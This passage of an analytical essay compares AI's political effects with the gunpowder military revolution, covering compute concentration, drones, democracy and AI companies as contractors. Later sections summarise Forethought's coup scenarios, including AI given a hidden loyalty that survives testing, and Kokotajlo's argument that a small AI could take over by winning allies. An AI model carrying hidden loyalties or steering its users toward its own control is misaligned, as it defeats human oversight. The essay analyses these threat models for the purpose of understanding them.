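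Cheap firearms could weaken central power, because a ruler's challengers can buy them too. One contributor to a discussion on the blog Broadstreet predicted that firearms would decentralise power "in theory" while cannon would centralise it. Another guessed that AI favours centralisation, reasoning that the outcome depends on how large a supply chain a technology needs.

A musket was cheap, but muskets won battles only when hundreds of drilled men fired them in turn, and only a well-funded ruler could keep such men together. The cost of one weapon is therefore different from the cost of the smallest force that can achieve something with it. Cannon were expensive by both measures, while muskets were cheap only by the first.

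Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, looks like cannon in how it is produced. Training and running the models takes enormous clusters of specialised chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the global total.

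People can share an AI system's output far more easily than a cannon. Before and during the Iran war, a Shanghai company, MizarVision, published AI-labelled satellite images of American forces. Iran later struck some of the places shown, according to a report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The case shows how a weaker state could benefit from AI without building a frontier model, though it does not prove that Iran relied on the images.

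Drones resemble firearms more closely. A few of them can do serious damage, so a force large enough for sabotage is cheap. Holding a front line, as Ukraine does, takes thousands of drones along with factories, operators and replacements, which again favours whoever has a treasury. Cheap drones also threaten AI's expensive infrastructure. An Iranian Shahed drone hit an Amazon data centre during the war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate of a nineteen-fold rise in the price of war insurance in the Gulf, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

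*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, Spring 2026) predicts that power will fragment in some places and centralise in others. It starts from two operations in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, using AI trained to recognise the aircraft and their weakest points. Israel launched drones from inside Iran against radar and missile sites. The essay argues that states can no longer count on distance to protect what lies deep in their territory. In fragile regions, rebels and terrorists could use the same methods, leaving governments in charge only in name. Warlords or companies might take over, as the Hudson's Bay Company once governed much of North America for the British Empire.

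Stronger states would instead harden their borders, use AI to monitor private communications and replace much of their bureaucracy with AI. The essay calls the result an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign, and accepts that liberals would be right to call it a police state.

This resembles the military revolution thesis, but the essay's historical argument is about the printing press. Printing spread literacy and helped to break up Catholic Europe, and the Church responded by becoming more centralised and professional. The essay predicts that the nation-state will do the same. It doesn't rely on Roberts or Parker, and taxes and credit play little part in its argument. Its two examples also fit the prediction badly, because both attackers were states with capable intelligence services. The case for fragmentation remains mostly conjecture until a rebel group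 does something comparable.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a similar pair of possible outcomes, but their argument does not rely on war. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where state and society are about equally strong. If the state is too strong, the result is a "despotic Leviathan", and if it is too weak, an "absent Leviathan".

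Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could either strengthen or weaken a state. Officials could use it to watch every camera feed continuously and punish every small offence. In 2022, for instance, regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers routinely do. But citizens and companies could also use AGI to hide money, invent identities or organise faster than a government can follow. Both uses would change how hard it is to govern. This argument may well be right, but it doesn't depend on the military revolution thesis or support it.

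### Electricity as a rival analogy

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that spread through the whole economy. This may be a better comparison than gunpowder. A general-purpose technology affects armies through many small applications and also makes the industry behind them more productive.

A new technology can take a long time to have its full effect. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after factories had changed their layout and power stations had spread. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships. Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that AI's largest military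 effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

The pace at which Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through a military now looks too slow. AI was helping to choose hundreds of targets a day by 2026. This alone does not refute them, because their claim is about a technology spreading across a whole military, and the French were already using electric searchlights in 1870. A better objection is that electrification had to wait for people to train as electrical engineers, while AI can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that new general-purpose technologies have been taking less time to raise productivity.

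Ding and Dafoe's prediction about which militaries gain has held up better. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Daniel Drezner had suggested that commercial technology spreads quickly and narrows military gaps, although for Horowitz this was only one possible scenario. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army needs more than a dynamo to electrify. They expect militaries that can draw on a broad civilian industry and many competent engineers to gain more than those with a few star researchers.

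Russia before the First World War is Ding and Dafoe's main evidence. Its military trained scientists, sponsored research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on imports that the war cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could listen to Russian orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. To check that Russia was not simply backward in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology, and found that Russia was much closer to Britain. The check is imperfect because Russian submarines also depended on German diesel-electric engines. In addition, one comparison between two countries cannot establish a general rule.

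Still, the case shows that the gunpowder analogy leaves out the need for an industry that takes decades to grow. More money would have helped Siena, but the Russian army lacked such an industry even though it was already spending heavily on electricity.

### Who pays for the computing

Private companies own most of the industry behind frontier AI, which creates a problem for link 3. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest US technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, and no government had to create a tax to raise that money. By comparison, Schneider and Macdonald count $10.4 billion for autonomous systems in the US defence authorisation for 2020, of which $6 billion was for missiles. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, and companies build most of their computing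 for commercial customers.

American states give up revenue to attract data centres. In a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, typical state tax incentives are worth about $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt facility, while a year's delay costs the same facility roughly $550 million. A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, compared with 42 in Germany. The model uses public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but if it is roughly right, a government can help most by issuing permits and connecting sites to the grid quickly. That takes administrative capacity, though of a different kind from what early modern states needed to pay for their armies.

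AI could also strengthen public finances by improving tax collection. Bullock and colleagues point out that automated US tax audits fall heavily on poor families because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, revenue is inversely proportional to the cost of centralising taxes, so halving that cost would double revenue even if the threat of war stayed the same. Such a change would fit Black's sequence, in which administration improves first and military power follows.

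### AI companies as military contractors

States relied on private money and expertise to fight wars long before AI, as Parrott's work on military contractors shows. King (2025), in *AI, Automation, and War*, describes a similar dependence today. He studied how armed forces have used AI over the past decade and concluded that it will not replace commanders and combatants. But armed forces now bring civilian technologists into operational headquarters, and King sees in this a "military-tech complex" that could become as powerful as the military-industrial complex of the last century. Freedman (2026), reviewing the book for *Foreign Affairs*, notes that military contracts first spurred the digital revolution, whereas armed forces now rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir.

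A 2026 dispute showed how much bargaining power such a company has. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon limited how the military could use its Claude models, and the company objected in particular to mass surveillance. The Trump administration stopped working with the company, turned to its rival OpenAI and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". About a week later, Noah Smith reported in Asia Times that the two sides were talking again.

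Smith argues that a state must keep its monopoly on force, so it cannot let a private company control a technology that may become as powerful as nuclear weapons. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that voters elect the president but not Anthropic's chief executive. The policy writer Dean Ball agrees that the military probably should not accept such terms. But he thinks the right response was to cancel the contract, and that threatening to ruin a company for refusing a deal undermines private property. Smith's argument does not require that penalty.

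Like early modern military contractors, AI companies have capital and skills that the government lacks, and they can set conditions. But a colonel who raised a regiment on credit needed the ruler to repay him, usually out of war taxes. An AI company with millions of civilian customers is more independent because it can afford to lose a military contract.

In other ways an AI company is weaker than its early modern counterparts. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a competitor almost at once. The designation also threatened the company's civilian business, because strict enforcement could have cut it off from suppliers and partners such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Few early modern rulers had that kind of power over their bankers. Wallenstein commanded the armies he raised, and the Janissaries were strong enough to block reform. Anthropic could refuse to supply a service, but like any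 AI company it had no troops to resist the government's response.

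## Whether AI lets a few people rule or conquer many

Governments rely on troops who can refuse orders. Several writers argue that AI will let rulers do without these troops, and that political rights will then lose one of their supports. A separate argument is that a small group, or an AI system itself, could conquer opponents who appear far stronger. Both resemble link 4, the claim that rulers who build and pay for the new forces prevail over rivals at home and abroad, though cost plays little part in either argument.

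### Soldiers, workers and the vote

The blogger Noah Smith gave a simple version of the argument about rights. His 2013 Quartz article, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, starts in 1400 with a horse archer, a nobleman who has trained all his life. A farmer with a gun and two weeks' training kills him. Smith's *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014) argued that once autonomous drones cost less than infantry, popular uprisings could stop being a threat, and the rich people who own the drones would have less need of everyone else. He imagined the rich living in fortified enclaves guarded by robots while most of the population struggled outside. First Things' *The New Gunpowder* (2014) summed up his view as "the one who rules is the one who controls the bots".

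Smith's example of the farmer fits early modern war poorly, because muskets won battles only when drilled and paid troops used them. The AK-47, which Smith also mentions, fits his argument better, since guerrillas with cheap rifles have defied great powers. But if the argument rests on the AK-47, the age of people power would be much shorter than the 700 years in the article's full title.

Smith's later Noahpinion post, *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), uses a different history, drawn from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that the regimes that survived gunpowder warfare were the ones that built bureaucracies to collect taxes to pay for it. Smith observes that firearms were common by the 1400s but armies became huge only in the 1600s, and infers that societies had to change before the weapons could have their full effect. His reasoning is close to Roberts and Parker's,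 and it leads him to recommend industrial policy and alliances so that the United States can match China's output of drones. He does not repeat the claim that people lose their rights when rulers stop needing them.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong during the Iran war, gives three common explanations for the spread of democracy:

- Gunpowder let mass armies defeat knights.
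- Citizens accept higher taxes from a government they regard as their own.
- A movement strong enough to win a civil war can usually win an election instead, so democracies rarely have to fight one.

The essay suggests that AI could undo much of this. Robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and surveillance may make dissenters easy to find. A state that controls automated factories may no longer need many willing taxpayers.

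One reader objected that infantry had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. Another thought that rights go to soldiers who are numerous enough to need a vote and skilled enough to be hard to replace, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. If so, who gets rights depends largely on whether wars are decided by young engineers flying drones or by an executive who controls a frontier model. Ukraine's shortage of trained drone operators suggests that the engineers still matter, although AI guidance is making them less necessary.

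A third reader argued that no number of robots can secure a mine among a hostile population unless their owner is willing to kill or expel everyone nearby, so rulers will still need consent. The reply was that a ruler who wants only raw materials and more robots can do without consent. The disagreement is largely about how much violence a ruler would be willing to use, and the history of muskets doesn't help settle it.

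The most systematic version of the argument is Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), which reviews research on why democracies arise and last. It ranks the automation of labour, and the inequality that could follow, as a greater threat to democracy than military automation. Elites shared power partly because they needed soldiers and educated workers. If AI can do both jobs, elites would still have to accept the burdens of democracy, such as redistribution, but would get little in return. They might still provide services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do. The ranking is a judgement based on other people's research, and von Knebel does not measure the two effects against each other. It seems reasonable, though, because a country at peace needs far more workers than soldiers.

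The same review casts doubt on the idea that guns in private hands protect democracy. Von Knebel reports little correlation worldwide between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO air power to bring down Gaddafi. Defenders of the idea reply that rebels don't have to be able to win. If crushing a revolt would be worse for a ruler than making concessions, the threat of revolt is enough. On this view, AI matters even where the government would have won anyway, because surveillance and autonomous weapons make repression easier.

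Von Knebel concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the main cause of modern democracy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the review deliberately leaves out revolutions and concentrates on reforms that rulers started or helped along. Even so, it cites Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

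Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) focuses more on obedience than on bargaining. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and anyone planning a coup has to win some of them over. AI soldiers and officials loyal to one person would remove that obstacle. In one scenario, a country in a stand-off with a rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company gives its systems a hidden loyalty that survives testing and passes from one generation to the next.

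A plotter might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup.

This argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and cyber attack. It does not rely on Roberts or Parker, but Ottoman history still illustrates it. The Janissaries could block the sultan's reforms because they were an organised body of men who could refuse him. This hurt Ottoman finances but limited the sultan's power. Robot soldiers would provide no such limit unless someone had designed them to refuse certain orders.

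### Why bigger armies often meant weaker parliaments

Rights mostly did not spread in early modern Europe as armies grew, although they should have if rulers grant rights when they need soldiers and money. Liberal democracy became the dominant form of government in Europe only in the nineteenth century, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018). The evidence von Knebel cites on war and voting also comes from a later period. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when governments wanted to compensate the people they were conscripting.

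*Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) clarifies what happened earlier. Medieval monarchs generally needed a parliament's consent to raise a war tax, but could then spend the money as they pleased. Parliaments could not audit the spending and were reluctant to pay. This deadlock became more dangerous as money came to matter more in war. To end it, either the crown had to take over taxation or parliament had to take over spending.

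Cox and colleagues traced these reforms in 101 territories belonging to nine western European monarchies. By 1789 more than half of the territories had given the crown control of taxes, and 10 percent had given parliament control of spending. War pushed territories towards crown control of taxes. If a monarch had fought continuously for the previous decade, a territory's yearly chance of reducing its parliament's power over taxes was 3.6 percentage points higher than if the monarch had not fought at all. Cox and colleagues think the crown usually won because a monarch could act alone and buy off opponents one at a time, while the defenders of parliament had to organise.

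Monarchs had to bargain for war funds. In exchange, all but one of the absolutist monarchies in the study let regional assemblies or towns control some of the spending. The bargain was with nobles and towns, and ordinary soldiers had no part in it. Nobles and towns had leverage because the crown relied on them to collect taxes, having no officials of its own to do it.

In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), Brian Downing tried to explain why a few states kept constitutional government. He argued that medieval western Europe already had a basis for liberal democracy in its representative assemblies, but that serious military danger tended to destroy them and produce an authoritarian state organised around the army. According to Monotonous Menagerie's notes on the book (2010), this was especially likely when a country relied on domestic resources. Downing's main examples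 are Brandenburg-Prussia and France.

Constitutional government survived where a state could fight without making such heavy demands on its own people. The sea protected England, the Dutch Republic could draw on its trading wealth, and Sweden made foreign territory pay for much of its war in Germany. Poland also kept its assembly, but it eventually lost its independence.

Smith expects a ruler who needs a lot from the population to concede rights, whereas Downing found that such rulers often took what they needed by force. If Downing is right, AI that made war less demanding would remove one reason for governments to override their parliaments. It could also reduce the parliaments' leverage. A government that got most of its revenue from a few owners of data centres would have to bargain with those owners and could pay less attention to everyone else.

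### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

Parker thought the military revolution also helped Europeans dominate other continents, because a military and naval advantage often made expansion both possible and profitable. By 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun outside Britain, Europeans already controlled about 35 percent of the world's land, counting Europe itself and former colonies (Hoffman 2015, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*).

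Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) restated this claim in *Arms and the Asian*, but conceded that the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru did not particularly need the military revolution. They fought few sieges and even fewer naval battles, and their opponents had neither guns nor steel weapons. Asian armies had both. At Panipat in 1526, Babur, who founded the Mughal Empire in India, used cannon and matchlock guns, and one of his gunnery experts was probably a former Ottoman subject. Pizarro brought down the Incas with 168 men, but a force of that size could not have destroyed the Mughals.

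The artillery fortress was the only European innovation that proved useful everywhere. Hoffman describes how the Portuguese fort at Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, held out against a force ten times larger in 1568. Subrahmanyam and Parker date most European expansion against the most advanced Asian societies to after 1650, when competition among Europeans had produced further innovations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used some of the same conquests to argue about AI, without citing Parker. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, discusses three commanders:

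| Commander | Dates | European soldiers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519–1521 | about 500 at landing, about 1,000 in the final assault | Aztec Empire, several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | from 1532 | 168 on arrival | Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |

Kokotajlo argues from them that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even though it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place beforehand, is divided internally, and has only a modest lead in technology and cunning. Cortés's expedition, for example, was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI could take over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances", or at least that this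 is less implausible than people sometimes think.

He was answering the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle. In the AI version, one human faction follows its AI advisers and wins, and by the end of the conflict the advisers are effectively in charge.

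This argument is about conquest by small forces. It doesn't depend on taxes, credit or standing armies, and it could be right even if Roberts and Parker were entirely wrong about the military revolution.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main reason the Spaniards won in the Americas. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. He replied that Afonso won without the help of an epidemic, and that even a 90 percent fall in population would have left the Spaniards hugely outnumbered. The second reply is weak by itself, because an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command.

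Hoffman's evidence is more helpful to Kokotajlo. Disease clearly helped Cortés, but it does not explain his victory. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in late 1520 and killed the ruler, but it also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to make him fight a three-month siege. Some researchers doubt that smallpox had reached the Incas before Pizarro did.

The number of native allies is a harder objection to answer. By Hoffman's count, Cortés had 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native Americans in the final campaign, so about 99 percent of his army was native. Hoffman argues that the allies joined because they could not beat the Aztecs alone. Spanish weapons could break the Aztec lines and let the allies use their numbers, and Cortés's thirteen small armed galleys helped cut off food to the Aztec capital.

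Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial, and winning them over is central to his account. By his figures, Cortés's side had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the end, and the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000. The case is therefore evidence that five hundred men could come to lead a coalition that may have been about as large as the army it faced, not that they could defeat an empire of millions by themselves.

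Kokotajlo also anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his examples. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso after a short search. He thinks three such conquerors from one small region cannot be a coincidence. He may be right, but a search for successes leaves out the failures. When someone asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Hoffman adds that the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola. Because Kokotajlo's cases leave out such failures, they cannot show how likely these conquests are. He claims only that they are "occasionally possible", which the failures do not refute.

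A bigger problem is that none of the three cases combines a small technological lead with the conquest of an empire. In Mexico and Peru the Spaniards took whole empires, but Subrahmanyam and Parker call those contests "deeply unequal". Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the technological gap, and notes that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. In the Indian Ocean the gap was smaller, and Afonso took ports rather than an empire.

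The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further and rejects the military explanation altogether. His book *Empires of the Weak* argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. Their overseas expeditions were tiny and almost never used the massed volleys that Roberts described. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and especially to European deference towards powerful non-Western states. Europeans dominated the sea largely because many Asian and African rulers had little interest in it.

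Sharman's case against the claim that drilled infantry conquered the world is strong for the sixteenth century but weaker for the late eighteenth. By the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and money and sea power helped it defeat the southern kingdom of Mysore, a pattern that looks much like link 4.

Sharman and Kokotajlo agree that allies were important, and this part of the precedent applies best to AI. The city of Tlaxcala joined Cortés to get rid of the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Governments or companies that rely on an AI system to beat a rival could make the same mistake as Tlaxcala, and the system could take control without being stronger than all of them together. It is much less certain that a modest lead would be enough. If the system's opponents had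 comparable AI of their own, their position would be more like the Mughals' than the Aztecs'.
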